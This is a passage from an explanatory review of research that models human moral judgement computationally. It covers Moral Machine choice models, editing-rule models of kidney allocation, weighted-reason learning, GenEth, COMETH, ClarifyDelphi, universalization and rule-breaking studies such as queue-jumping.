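The largest gaps between the hybrid and the network were more useful. Many involved a human crossing illegally and a pet crossing legally. In an example from the earlier version, the car is heading for a pregnant woman and can swerve into a cat. About 78 percent of players saved the woman, and the network predicted 80 percent, but the hybrid predicted only 41 percent. It had added the penalty for illegal crossing to the penalty for swerving, and together they outweighed the extra value it gave the woman over the cat. Players seem to have decided mostly by whether each character was human or animal, so Agrawal and colleagues gave the model a separate feature for that contrast and for five others, such as old against young. They then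 repeated the process three times, adding exceptions and combinations.

| Model | What it counts | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Swerving and illegal crossing | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | The 20 characters | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | Both of these | 75.6% |
| Hybrid, first revision | Also six contrasts, such as human against animal | 76.0% |
| Hybrid, fourth revision | Also further contrasts, exceptions and combinations | 76.8% |
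| Neural network | Any pattern in the same basic inputs | 76.8% |

Because players disagree, giving the majority's answer to every dilemma would match only 80.4 percent of judgements. This figure is an overestimate, because Agrawal and colleagues took the majorities from the same judgements they scored. An automatic search that started with every two-way and three-way combination of the basic features reached only 75.8 percent. The contrast between humans and animals depends on all the characters on both sides at once, so combinations of two or three features can't express it.

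The final model matches the network, but its roughly 210 weights make it harder to read than the word "interpretable" suggests. A man has a weight of 0.339, a dog 0.333 and an old man 0.271. A separate weight of 1.034 favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals, so the dog's higher weight doesn't mean that players would save a dog before an old man. Readers can look up each weight, but they can no longer tell from any single one how much players value anything.

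### Three patterns that survived a new test

After searching so much data for patterns, Agrawal and colleagues needed to check that the ones they found weren't due to chance. They published their predictions in advance and recruited 2,086 people online for three experiments, all testing cases where simply adding feature weights should fail.

In the first, people chose between a dog and a human. When the car was heading for a human who was crossing legally, 65 percent of people saved a criminal, compared with 87 to 89 percent who saved a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. People saved criminals less often in all 18 comparisons. The researchers call this "criminal dehumanization", which may be too strong a term, since most people in the experiment still saved the criminal over the dog.

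The second experiment was about responsibility. In an additive model, adding the same adult to both sides changes nothing, because the two weights cancel. This was roughly true in the Moral Machine data when children crossed legally, but not when they crossed illegally. When the car was heading for a boy crossing illegally, 64 percent of players saved him rather than an old man. Adding a man to each side reduced the share who saved the boy's side to 52 percent. Players may excuse children who cross alone but blame an adult who should have known better. In the experiment, three of the four effects that Agrawal and colleagues predicted were statistically significant. So was one of the eight differences they expected not to find.

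The third dealt with crossings that had no signal, where nobody could tell who was in the wrong. People treated the missing signal as about halfway between legal and illegal crossing when the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, but almost as illegal crossing when it was heading for a man or a large person. For example, they spared a man rather than a woman 14 percent of the time with no signal, compared with an average of 25 percent over the legal and illegal versions. The results matched all eight predictions. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people resolve the doubt in favour of whomever they already want to save.

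A person still had to look through the errors and think of new features. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, used a language model for this. Another model, trained on many psychology experiments, picked out the choices that the readable model should have been able to predict, and the language model rewrote the readable model's code to account for them. Within five rounds, the best rewritten model fitted about as well as the model trained on the experiments. The task was to choose between products rated by four experts, so it is still unknown whether the method would find anything as odd as the missing-signal effect in moral data.

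### Does a good fit show how people decide?

The final model matches the network, which shows that it captures nearly everything the network could learn from the game's list of features. Kim and colleagues note that they trained and tested their model on data from the same source, and that trying the weights on other kinds of dilemma would be a stronger test. In an everyday dispute, somebody first has to decide what the features are, and a model that starts from a finished list skips that part of the judgement.

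Even if a model has the right features, people may not make moral choices by adding them up. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should get a kidney. Ten used thresholds or otherwise changed how a feature counted, for instance by considering whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Some ignored most of the features to make the choice manageable, and some gave each patient points. Four changed their minds during the interview. Few participants seemed to describe a weighted sum, though the sample is small and people's accounts of their own thinking can be wrong.

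Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to build such habits into the model. Each feature first passes through its own "editing rule", which may ignore it, flatten it above a threshold or leave it alone. A fixed rule then compares the edited totals. If option *x* has features *x*ᵢ and option *y* has features *y*ᵢ, the probability of choosing *x* is

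σ( Σᵢ [*h*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − *h*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ)] ),

where *h*ᵢ is the editing rule for feature *i* and σ is an S-shaped function such as the logistic. Cousins and colleagues derive this form from a few assumptions. The main ones are that the order of the options makes no difference, that comparing *x* with *y* and *y* with *z* settles how *x* compares with *z*, and that the effects of changing two features combine without further interaction. If every editing rule is a straight line and σ is logistic, the result is the choice model from the start of this section. A second version lets one feature change the editing rules for the others.

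Researchers fitted a new model separately to each of 55 people, who had each made several hundred kidney-allocation decisions. For one participant, P4, having one dependent instead of none mattered far more than having two instead of one, and the years a patient stood to gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. Ordinary logistic regression, which fits straight-line weights, captured neither pattern, yet it predicted 76 percent of P4's choices, compared with 78 percent for the new model. Across all participants, both methods were 90 percent accurate in one study, while in the other the new model was 90 percent accurate and logistic regression 89 percent.

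Two models can score this closely even if only one of them matches how a person decides. Suppose someone gives a patient one point for having any dependents. A linear model wrongly gives more credit for two dependents than for one, but it still agrees with the person whenever one patient has dependents and the other has none. They can disagree only when both patients have dependents, and even then another feature may decide the case. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore a weak test of how someone decides. The difference was larger for five simulated decision-makers that followed known rules, where the new model averaged 89 percent accuracy and logistic regression averaged 85 percent.

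The new model still had no advantage on one simulated rule, which counted how many features favoured each patient and chose the patient with more. This rule's choices can form a cycle. If patient A scores 2, 1 and 0 on three features, patient B scores 1, 0 and 2, and patient C scores 0, 2 and 1, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two features. No model that gives each patient a total score can reproduce this cycle, because totals always put the patients in a consistent order.

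People break the other assumptions too. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that real choices sometimes depend on the order of the options, and that their model may describe how people would like to decide more than how they do. They also say that user studies have yet to show whether people understand and trust the fitted rules. Such evidence matters if the aim is to reassure people like the interview participant who said AI systems "don't think like a human".

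A person may not even have one set of rules to recover. The kidney decisions come from Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), who questioned people ten times over two weeks for *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Models they trained on different sessions made significantly different predictions, which suggests that some participants changed how they decided. Cousins and colleagues pooled each person's answers across the sessions, so if someone gave weight to dependents in the first week and ignored them in the second, the fitted model would show moderate concern for them throughout.

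## How can a model represent what context changes?

Adding up fixed weights can't explain why the Moral Machine players were less willing to save a boy crossing illegally once each side also included an adult. This finding is about people's judgements, but philosophers have a parallel dispute about normative reasons themselves, and some engineers have borrowed from it.

### Does a reason count the same everywhere?

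*Atomists* think that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case does so in every case. *Holists* think that the same fact can count for nothing in another case, or even count against the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Humour is usually a reason to make a remark. If the remark is also offensive, a holist can say that the humour no longer counts in its favour. An atomist would say that the humour still counts a little, but that the offence outweighs it.

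Both of them would keep quiet, so we can't tell from their verdicts who is right. A clearer case comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, by Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of holism. Suppose you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. If something now looks red to you, that is evidence that it is blue, not weak evidence that it is red, outweighed by your knowledge of the drug. Dancy thinks it would be strange if moral reasons worked differently from reasons for belief. For example, the fact that an act is illegal is often a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for somebody protesting against an intrusive law.

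Atomists can answer by including the context in the reason. A promise made under threat may not count, but perhaps the full reason was always "I promised, freely, to do something that isn't immoral", which counts in every context. Dancy objects that the parts of this longer reason do different jobs. The promise is a reason to do what you promised, whereas the absence of threats only allows the promise to be a reason. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, instead argues that Dancy's examples involve reasons that aren't ultimate. Perhaps a joke's humour matters only because people enjoy it, and enjoyment always counts. Crisp also finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act.

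A programmer doesn't have to settle whether circumstances are part of a reason or conditions attached to it, because both approaches can produce the same verdicts. But they aren't equally easy to learn. Suppose ten circumstances can each affect how much a promise counts. If a system treats every combination of them as a separate reason, it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 weights, and most of those combinations may never appear in its training data. It needs only eleven numbers if it stores one default weight for promises and one number for the effect of each circumstance.

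This saving depends on each circumstance having a fairly regular effect. Many holists are *particularists*, who deny that moral thought depends on principles, and they may doubt that the effects are regular. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, critics reply that context could change the force of reasons according to rules. Kant arguably held such a view, in which someone's happiness counts in favour of an act if the moral law permits it and otherwise counts for nothing. The rules would also have to nest, because exceptions often have their own exceptions, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* observes.

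### A cake, a promise and a stolen toy

*Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) expresses a moderate form of holism as a model a computer can use. In this *weighing reasons model*, each reason has a direction, for or against an act, and a default weight that the context can change. An *amplifier* increases the weight, an *attenuator* reduces it, and an *undercutter* cancels it.

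In an example from Alcaraz and colleagues, your mother has given you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it. You are now on a video call with her. The cake is in front of you, and your hungry niece is beside you. You and your niece would each enjoy the cake, but she stole a toy from another child earlier today. They made up the weights in the example.

| Fact | Role | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
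| You promised to eat the cake | Reason for eating it | 2 |
| You would enjoy it | Reason for eating it | 2 |
| Your niece is hungry | Reason for giving it to her | 3 |
| Your niece would enjoy it | Reason for giving it to her | 2 |
| Your niece stole a toy | Reason against giving it to her | 3 |
| She sincerely regrets the theft | Attenuates the theft | 2 |
| Your mother releases you from the promise | Undercuts the promise | 3 |

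An act is permissible if no alternative has a higher total, and required if it is the only permissible one. If only the five reasons count, eating the cake scores 2 + 2 = 4 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, so eating it is required.

Now add the last two facts. The simplest of the paper's four formulas is additive:

final weight = max(0, default weight + amplifiers − attenuators),

and the final weight is 0 if anything undercuts the reason. Your niece's regret lowers the weight of the theft from 3 to 1, and your mother's release lowers the weight of the promise from 2 to 0. Eating the cake now scores 2 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so you have to give it to your niece. It takes both facts to produce this verdict. If your niece is sorry but your mother holds you to your promise, the options tie at 4. If your mother releases you but your niece isn't sorry, they tie at 2.

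Undercutting a reason is different from outweighing it. The rescuer who misses dinner still owes the friend an apology, but you don't owe your mother one, because she released you from your promise. The model can also represent exceptions to exceptions. If your mother was only joking, that would undercut her release, and the promise would regain its weight.

The other three formulas multiply and divide. In the multiplicative one, an attenuator of weight *a* divides a reason's weight by 1 + *a*. All four formulas give the same answer for the stolen toy, since 3 / (1 + 2) is also 1, but their answers differ when an attenuator is strong. If your niece's regret had a weight of 4, the additive formula would cancel the theft's weight completely, while the multiplicative one would reduce it to 3/5.

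An ordinary choice model could also handle the cake example if it had an extra weight for the combination of a promise and a release. The weighing reasons model specifies which combinations the learner should look for, and it lets a reader see that the promise stopped counting as a reason because your mother released you.

### Learning the weights from decided cases

Alcaraz and colleagues learn the weights with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. It starts with ten candidate lists, each with one number between 0 and 5 for every reason, modifier and undercutter. The fitness of a list is the number of training cases in which it gives exactly the right set of permissible acts. Fitter lists are more likely to survive. The algorithm replaces some of the others with offspring, which it makes by cutting two parent lists at the same point and swapping the ends.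 It also occasionally changes a weight to a random value, so that the search doesn't get stuck on a mediocre answer. After at most 100 rounds, it returns the best list.

The researchers tested this on artificial cases. A program built a large random network of reasons, modifiers and undercutters with known weights, drew 500 cases from it, and worked out which of five acts were permissible in each. The researchers gave the algorithm the structure of every case but not the weights, and trained it on the answers to 200 of them. With 50 considerations in the network, it got about 90 percent of the other 300 cases right. With 100, it got well over 80 percent.

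Accuracy also stayed above 90 percent when the researchers replaced up to 40 percent of the training answers with random ones. But random errors are the easiest kind to overcome, because they don't all push the weights in the same direction. If the people supplying the answers consistently underrate promises made to children, the algorithm will learn to underrate those promises too.

Alcaraz and colleagues suspected that much of the model's accuracy came from its structure, so they also tried giving every consideration the same weight instead of learning the weights. This got 62 to 73 percent of cases right, depending on the formula, so learning the weights added only about 22 to 28 points. Knowing which facts are reasons, and which considerations undercut others, seems to matter at least as much as knowing how much weight each one has.

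A drawback of the method is that somebody has to supply the structure. The researchers suggest that professional ethicists could do it, but they haven't tested the method on real cases. A high score also doesn't mean that the algorithm has found the true weights. With the additive formula, doubling every weight in the cake example changes no verdict, and many quite different lists of weights may fit equally well if there are only a few decided cases.

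### Written principles from ethicists' cases

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) also learns from decided cases, but it produces principles in words instead of weights. An ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible acts, says which is better, and scores how far each act satisfies or violates each relevant duty. The system then learns from the differences between the two acts' scores.

One of their dilemmas is whether a car should take over from its driver. The duties are to avoid collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. If the driver is speeding wildly for no apparent reason, the car should take over, because taking over scores 4 points better on the speed limit and only 2 points worse on autonomy. If the driver is rushing a passenger to hospital, the car should leave the driver in control, because taking over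 would gain 2 points on the speed limit but lose 2 on autonomy and 2 on preventing harm.

GenEth learns by *inductive logic programming*, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. It starts with a principle under which any act is preferable to any alternative. It then adds minimum scores until the principle no longer supports any act the ethicist rejected. If this also excludes an act the ethicist chose, GenEth adds another clause to cover it. Six driving cases produced five clauses. Under one of them, an act is preferable if it scores at least 1 point higher on the speed limit and no more than 1 point lower on preventing harm. This clause supports stopping the reckless driver but not the hospital driver.

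If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to say what distinguishes them by adding a new feature or a finer scale. But GenEth has no separate category for modifiers or undercutters, which is why Alcaraz and colleagues call it "flat". It could represent your mother releasing you from your promise only as a lower score for keeping the promise.

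Anderson and Anderson chose logical rules partly because they had proved earlier that simple weights on duties can't capture every relationship between them. But weights are enough for their six driving cases. Giving staying in lane and preventing harm a weight of 2 each, and every other duty a weight of 1, produces the ethicist's answer in all six. Those weights also handle a case where the learned principle contradicts itself. Suppose the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and taking over would keep the car in its lane. Under the principle, an act is preferable if it is at least 1 point better at staying in lane, which means the car should take over, but also if it is at least 1 point better at preventing harm, which means it shouldn't. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything, and they expect more cases to refine the principle.

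Anderson and Anderson also put 28 questions from four areas to five ethicists, whose answers matched the system's 123 times out of 140, or 88 percent. About 60 percent of the questions came from the training cases. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who always agreed with the system. Without that person, the figure is 85 percent. On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with the system. Anderson and Anderson want machines to follow a consensus of ethicists and to stay out of decisions where ethicists disagree. Their test measures that consensus, so it is evidence that the system's answers are right only to the extent that the ethicists' answers are right.

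### Sorting cases by how people judge them

Both of these methods need a person to list what matters in each case. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) tried to infer the relevant circumstances from ordinary people's verdicts. Their system, COMETH, is a descriptive model.

With help from a language model, they wrote 300 short scenarios, 50 for each of six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect someone or something, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing, and taking part in an illegal protest. Each of 101 participants, most of them French or Spanish, judged about 50 scenarios by answering "blame", "neutral" or "support", so each scenario received about 17 judgements. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. The responses were 58.8 percent support, 23.5 percent neutral and 17.6 percent blame,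 which is consistent with ten, four and three people out of 17.

COMETH first works out what kind of act each scenario describes. A language model shortens the story to its main act, here "shoots stranger". Another model turns that phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a standard clustering algorithm sorts the lists into six groups. Grouping by meaning keeps killings separate from lies that receive the same verdicts. The shortening was unnecessary for these data. Clustering the full sentences recovered the six acts almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 out of 1, while the best score with shortened sentences was 0.90. Morlat and colleagues caution that their scenarios have unusually uniform wording.

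Within each kind of act, COMETH then groups scenarios that people judged similarly. It takes them one at a time and compares each with the existing groups, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

*D*(*P*, *Q*) = Σ *P*(*r*) ln[*P*(*r*) / *Q*(*r*)].

Here *r* runs over the three answers, *P* is the scenario's share of each answer and *Q* is the group's. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical. If the smallest one is below 0.12, the scenario joins that group, and otherwise it starts a new group. The group nearest to the farmer has 8.1 percent blame, 33.2 percent neutral and 58.7 percent support, so

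*D* = 0.176 ln(0.176/0.081) + 0.235 ln(0.235/0.332) + 0.588 ln(0.588/0.587) ≈ 0.056,

and the farmer joins it. Groups shift as they grow, so COMETH also checks whether any two have become nearly the same. It pools their verdicts, measures how far each group diverges from the pool, and merges them if the average is below 0.03.

The researchers chose these thresholds using artificial scenarios with 1,000 judgements each. Chance matters much more with only 17 judgements. Even if the 17 judges came from a population that matched a group exactly, their answers would diverge from it by about 0.06 on average, and by more than 0.12 about one time in eight. Merging can undo some of the splits this causes, but some groups may still reflect who happened to answer.

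Morlat and colleagues call each group a "moral context". This is an odd use of "context", because the members of a group share a pattern of verdicts. Two killings can belong to the same group even if people approved of them for different reasons.

COMETH uses the actual circumstances in its last stage. A language model reads the groups and lists five descriptive features for each, such as "rural barn" or "late at night", then marks whether each scenario has each feature. COMETH learns how to weight the features when it scores a scenario against the groups, and it predicts the most common verdict in the highest-scoring group. The farmer scored 1.02 for his own group and 0.74 for the runner-up, which COMETH converted to probabilities of 38 and 28 percent. It put him in the right group, but without much confidence.

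Learned features can be informative. Among the euthanasia scenarios, the feature "explicit consent only" pointed towards a group that people mostly supported. But the language model sometimes marked features that weren't in the story. It marked the farmer scenario as having an "armed attacker", although the only person we know to be armed is the farmer. It marked a father who steals food for his starving children as taking it from neighbours, a warehouse, a fruit stall and a cafeteria. Such marks can't explain people's verdicts, because the stories people judged didn't contain those features.

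### Did COMETH double the score?

COMETH's predictions matched the majority verdict in about 60 percent of scenarios, compared with about 30 percent for three language models that Morlat and colleagues simply prompted for a verdict. These were small open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 8B and Qwen 80B), well behind the leading models even when the paper appeared, so the comparison doesn't show whether a stronger model would do as well without COMETH.

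The 30 percent figure also appears to count answers in the wrong format as misses. Llama 8B failed to give one of the three permitted answers 20 to 55 percent of the time, depending on the prompt. Qwen 80B always gave a permitted answer, and it scored about 45 percent by itself and 59 percent as part of COMETH.

| Act | Qwen 80B, prompted | COMETH with Qwen 80B |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
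| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |

COMETH did much better than Qwen on three of the acts and worse on the other three, including both kinds of lying. The prompts asked Qwen to judge the morality of each act, not to predict what most participants would say, so its 15 percent on euthanasia may mean that its judgements differed from theirs, not that it couldn't predict them. COMETH had learned from the participants' verdicts on other euthanasia scenarios. The language model also seems to have written COMETH's features after reading all the scenarios, including those later used for testing, which would somewhat inflate COMETH's scores.

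Much depends on finding features that predict the verdicts, and even the researchers who wrote the scenarios couldn't always do this. When they used the features they had in mind while writing, agreement reached 94 percent for illegal protest and 90 percent for euthanasia, but only 44 percent for killing to protect.

### Asking for what is missing

Many people would want to know more before they judged the farmer, such as whether the stranger was armed or had any business near the barn. In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained a system to generate such questions. It works with Delphi, which was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank and gives the probabilities that an act is "bad", "ok" or "good".

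They consider a question worth asking if different answers would change the verdict. In training, the system writes a question about an act, and another model makes up two answers, one meant to support the usual verdict and one meant to undermine it. Delphi then judges the act again with each answer added. The system's reward is how far Delphi's two sets of probabilities diverge, on a measure like the one COMETH uses for merging. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system to make questions that earn higher rewards more likely.

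Suppose Delphi judges the act of offering someone a cup of coffee. In this invented example, it gives "good" 80 percent, "ok" 18 percent and "bad" 2 percent if the other person is a colleague, but 2, 8 and 90 percent if the other person is a toddler. The question "Who did you offer it to?" then scores about 0.52, out of a maximum of ln 2 (about 0.69). "When did you offer it?" scores almost zero if mornings and afternoons are equally good times for coffee.

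Before this stage, the system learned to write questions from examples by crowd workers, who wrote five questions for each of 6,425 situations. The workers differed in what they asked. For "tipping people decently", one asked whether the service was good and another asked whether the person could afford to tip. Two or more workers wrote exactly the same question in only 10 percent of situations.

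Pyatkin and colleagues then asked people to judge 500 new situations and to imagine two answers to each of the system's questions, one that would support their verdict and one that would reverse it. People could imagine both for 44 percent of ClarifyDelphi's questions, compared with 34 percent for the same system without the reward. The figure was 37 percent for questions that began with "why", so asking about a person's motive is a decent strategy, and it would help with situations like "I broke into a building" from the ETHICS dataset.

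A simpler method generated several questions for each situation and kept the one whose imagined answers produced the most divergent verdicts from Delphi. Its answers reversed Delphi's verdict 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for ClarifyDelphi. But people could think of both kinds of answer for only 35 percent of its questions. Delphi's verdicts evidently depend on somewhat different details than people's do, and a system that relies on one model to choose its questions will miss whatever that model misses. In use, a person answers up to three questions, and Delphi updates its verdict after each answer. The system doesn't check the answers, so someone who wants approval can make up excuses.

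Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, had language models write the missing context for everyday acts. Setting a fire, for example, is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable for revenge. The resulting dataset covers 115,000 acts from Social Chemistry and has 578,000 contexts, each with a short explanation of why it makes the act better or worse.

GPT-3 generated the first batch of contexts, and a filter trained on human ratings removed the bad ones. A much smaller model trained on the rest, then generated its own contexts. These went through the same filter and another that removed repetitions, and the small model then trained on those that remained. Human raters accepted 85.9 percent of a sample from the final dataset. A model trained on that dataset produced acceptable contexts 71 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for GPT-3.

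Some of the failures are funny, such as the suggestion that being in a relationship makes a moral difference to staying up all night. Others are debatable. Rao and colleagues count it as an error to say that offering people money is less acceptable if they are in financial difficulty, but that would be correct if the money came from a loan shark. The model also treated countries differently. When the researchers asked what would make a lack of free speech less acceptable, its first answer for Japan, Britain and the United States was "in a workplace setting", while its answers for China, India and Russia seemed to reflect worries about human rights. The researchers take this as a sign of Western bias and say that nobody should use the dataset as moral advice.

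The dataset records whether a context makes an act better or worse, but not whether it does so as a reason or as a modifier of other reasons. Dry grass gives you a new reason not to light a fire, because the fire could spread. Being at a barbecue mostly weakens the usual reasons against lighting one. The genetic algorithm of Alcaraz and colleagues needs the first labelled as a reason and the second as a modifier. The written explanations might help someone label the contexts, since "it's likely to burn out of control" is plainly a reason against the fire.

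## When may a rule be broken, and can a machine tell?

Nobody could list in advance every circumstance that changes how people judge a fire, such as dry grass or a barbecue. Yet people can judge exceptions they have never come across. Suppose a man eating soup in a deli drops his spoon on the floor while five people are queuing to order sandwiches. Most people think he can ask the cashier for a new one without waiting, although presumably hardly any of them learned a rule about spoons.

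*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways in which people might decide whether a rule may be broken. They can simply apply the rule, which is quick. If everybody has to wait their turn, then so does the person who wants to skip the line. They can weigh the outcomes, which makes it fine to shove somebody out of the path of a train. Or they can consider what the people affected would agree to. It may be all right to take coffee from a colleague's desk if you know she would say yes, perhaps because she sometimes runs out and will want some of yours.

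In ordinary life these methods mostly give the same answer, so psychologists can rarely tell from a verdict alone which one somebody used. They have therefore invented some odd cases in which the methods give different answers.

### What if everyone felt free to do it?

One way to work out what everybody could agree to is *universalization*, which means judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. The words "felt free" matter. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone already feels free to become one, and few people want to. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, turn the idea into a formula:

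*P*(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ[*U*(0) − *U*(*n*)] + β)).

Here *n* is the number of people who would do the act if they felt free to, *U*(*n*) is everyone's combined welfare if all *n* of them did it, and *U*(0) is everyone's combined welfare if nobody did. τ sets how strongly the difference between *U*(*n*) and *U*(0) affects the verdict, and β sets which way people lean when that difference is small. This is the logistic function from the choice models, applied to two imaginary worlds instead of two options.

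In the main test, twenty holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens. If more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version, the others don't want more fish. In the other, they would all like to use the hook but hold back because they worry about the fish.

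John does no harm in either version, so someone who looks only at rules or actual outcomes should judge them alike, while someone who universalizes should judge them differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that John's hook alone raises combined welfare by 0.1, but twenty hooks lower it by 2. If τ is 1 and β is −1, the formula predicts that 75 percent of people will accept John's hook when only he is interested and 27 percent when everyone is. The real figures were 76 and 44 percent.

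People might instead have taken the others' restraint as a sign that the community disapproved of the hook. Levine and colleagues tested this by keeping the restraint the same and changing only whether heavy use would destroy the fish. When it wouldn't, 93 percent accepted John's hook, compared with 51 percent when it would. In another version, John ran a tour boat and would lose nothing if the fish died out, but people still objected more when all the fishermen were interested. They were evidently thinking about everybody's welfare, not just John's.

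People endorse universalization more often than they use it. For acts like overfishing, people accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" as a convincing explanation of why the act was wrong in 77 percent of responses. But when participants each judged John's story six times, with a different number of interested fishermen each time, 55 percent always accepted his use of the hook and 18 percent never did. Only the other 27 percent changed their verdicts, mostly around the point where the fish population would start to suffer. That share is modest, given that the researchers chose this problem because it brings out universalization.

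The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that people learn to reason like this only as adults, and usually only after studying philosophy. Levine and colleagues gave children aged 4 to 11 a similar story about taking a stone from a path for a rock collection. Children were more likely to object if all the other children also wanted a stone, though the evidence is weaker than for adults. Of the 180 children who judged both versions, 143 gave the same answer twice, 26 changed their answer in the predicted direction and 11 in the opposite direction.

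Before applying the formula, a machine would also need to choose which description of an act to universalize. John's act falls under "everybody may use the hook", but also under "everybody called John may use the hook", which would be harmless. People seem to pick a sensible description without effort.

### What would the neighbour say?

*Virtual bargaining* means imagining whether the particular people involved would agree to an act if they could discuss it. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) studied it in *When rules are over-ruled*, using a deliberately strange story. A rich stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the house blue. The offer ranged from $100 to $1 million, and for one group of participants the stranger instead threatened to kill Hank's son. The damage ranged from a painted mailbox to a demolished house. Each of 360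 people judged ten kinds of damage, and another 100 estimated how much money an owner would want to agree to each.

As virtual bargaining predicts, people were more willing to accept a deal when the offer was larger, and less willing when the owner would want more compensation. But about 60 percent rejected every deal they saw, as if applying the rule about other people's property. The rest might just have been weighing outcomes, since a million dollars is worth far more than a coat of paint.

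The next experiment separated these explanations. Hank picks a stranger called Steve out of the phone book and can earn $1 million by painting Steve's house. He has also read about Carol, whose house somebody painted by mistake. If Hank should do as much good as possible, he should take the money and give it to charity. If he should help strangers who have ended up with unwanted paint, Carol has as good a claim as Steve. Of 163 participants, 42 percent thought it best to accept and pay only Steve. Nobody chose to pay only Carol, and under 2 percent chose charity. (Another 42 percent would have turned the stranger away.)

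In the first experiment, many participants thought Hank owed his neighbour half of what he received, whatever the damage. Half a million dollars is much more than it costs to repaint a mailbox, but it makes sense as a price the neighbour could hold out for, since Hank needs his permission. A belief that people should pay for damage they cause would also explain why Steve gets the money and Carol doesn't, but it wouldn't explain such a large payment.

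### Who may jump the queue?

Awad and colleagues studied more familiar exceptions. They kept 301 of 407 participants after an attention check and gave each person stories about one of three queues: at a deli, for a bathroom or at airport security. The stories covered 25 reasons for skipping the queue, and participants said whether each was acceptable.

| Reason for going to the front | Queue | Accepted by |
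|---|---|---|
| A diabetic customer urgently needs sugar | Deli | 89% |
| A customer dropped his soup spoon | Deli | 85% |
| A customer wants more tap water | Deli | 56% |
| A customer has questions about next week's catering order | Deli | 31% |
| A customer wants to order a sandwich | Deli | 21% |
| Someone is about to vomit | Bathroom | 86% |
| Someone needs to use the toilet | Bathroom | 25% |
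| A flight leaves in 20 minutes | Airport | 59% |
| A flight leaves in three hours | Airport | 19% |

These shares come from an appendix that appears to cover about 400 people, including most of those who failed the attention check. Careless answers pull shares towards 50 percent, so the real differences are probably larger.

No simple rule fits the pattern. One candidate is that you may skip the queue if you want something other than what people are queuing for. That works for the person who wants a spoon, but it would also let the catering customer through and make the diabetic wait.

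Participants also rated, from −50 to 50, how much better or worse off people would be: the person skipping the queue, the first, middle and last people in it, and everyone in it combined. The published list has no separate question about delay, so only these ratings reflect the harm of waiting. Two further questions covered how people would fare if everyone in the same situation skipped the queue, and how likely the situation was to arise on a given day.

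Answers to the question about everyone skipping the queue correlated most strongly with the verdicts. This is weaker evidence for universalization than the fishing study, because an act that would be bad if everyone did it usually does a little harm when one person does it. People may also have rated the consequences as worse because they already disapproved of the act. Awad and colleagues found that the order of the ratings and verdicts made no difference, but that doesn't rule this out.

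The benefit to the person skipping the queue had no clear effect, which is surprising when 89 percent of people would let the diabetic through. This is perhaps because the researchers compared people who had judged the same story. People who saw a large benefit to the diabetic were no more lenient than people who saw a small one. Need may still matter when people compare a diabetic with someone who just wants a sandwich.

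### From verdicts to a graph

Awad and colleagues extended the *CP-net* (conditional preference network) to put these findings into a form a machine could use. A CP-net is a graph of preferences that depend on circumstances, such as "I prefer red wine to white if we are having meat", other things being equal. An arrow runs from one variable to another if the first affects what somebody prefers about the second, and a table lists the preference for each combination of circumstances.

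In one example, John never lets anyone ahead of him in line at the airport. Elsewhere, he lets people in if he is on time but not if he is late. His CP-net has arrows from "place" and "time" to "let them in", and its table records his preference for each combination of place and time.

An ordinary CP-net cannot represent the reasoning that comes before a preference, such as estimating how much the queue will suffer. The researchers therefore defined a *SEP-net*, which has three kinds of variable. *Scenario variables* describe the situation, such as the place and the reason, and nobody has to prefer one value to another. *Evaluation variables* hold estimates that depend on the situation, such as the harm to the last person in the queue. The *preference variable* is the verdict.

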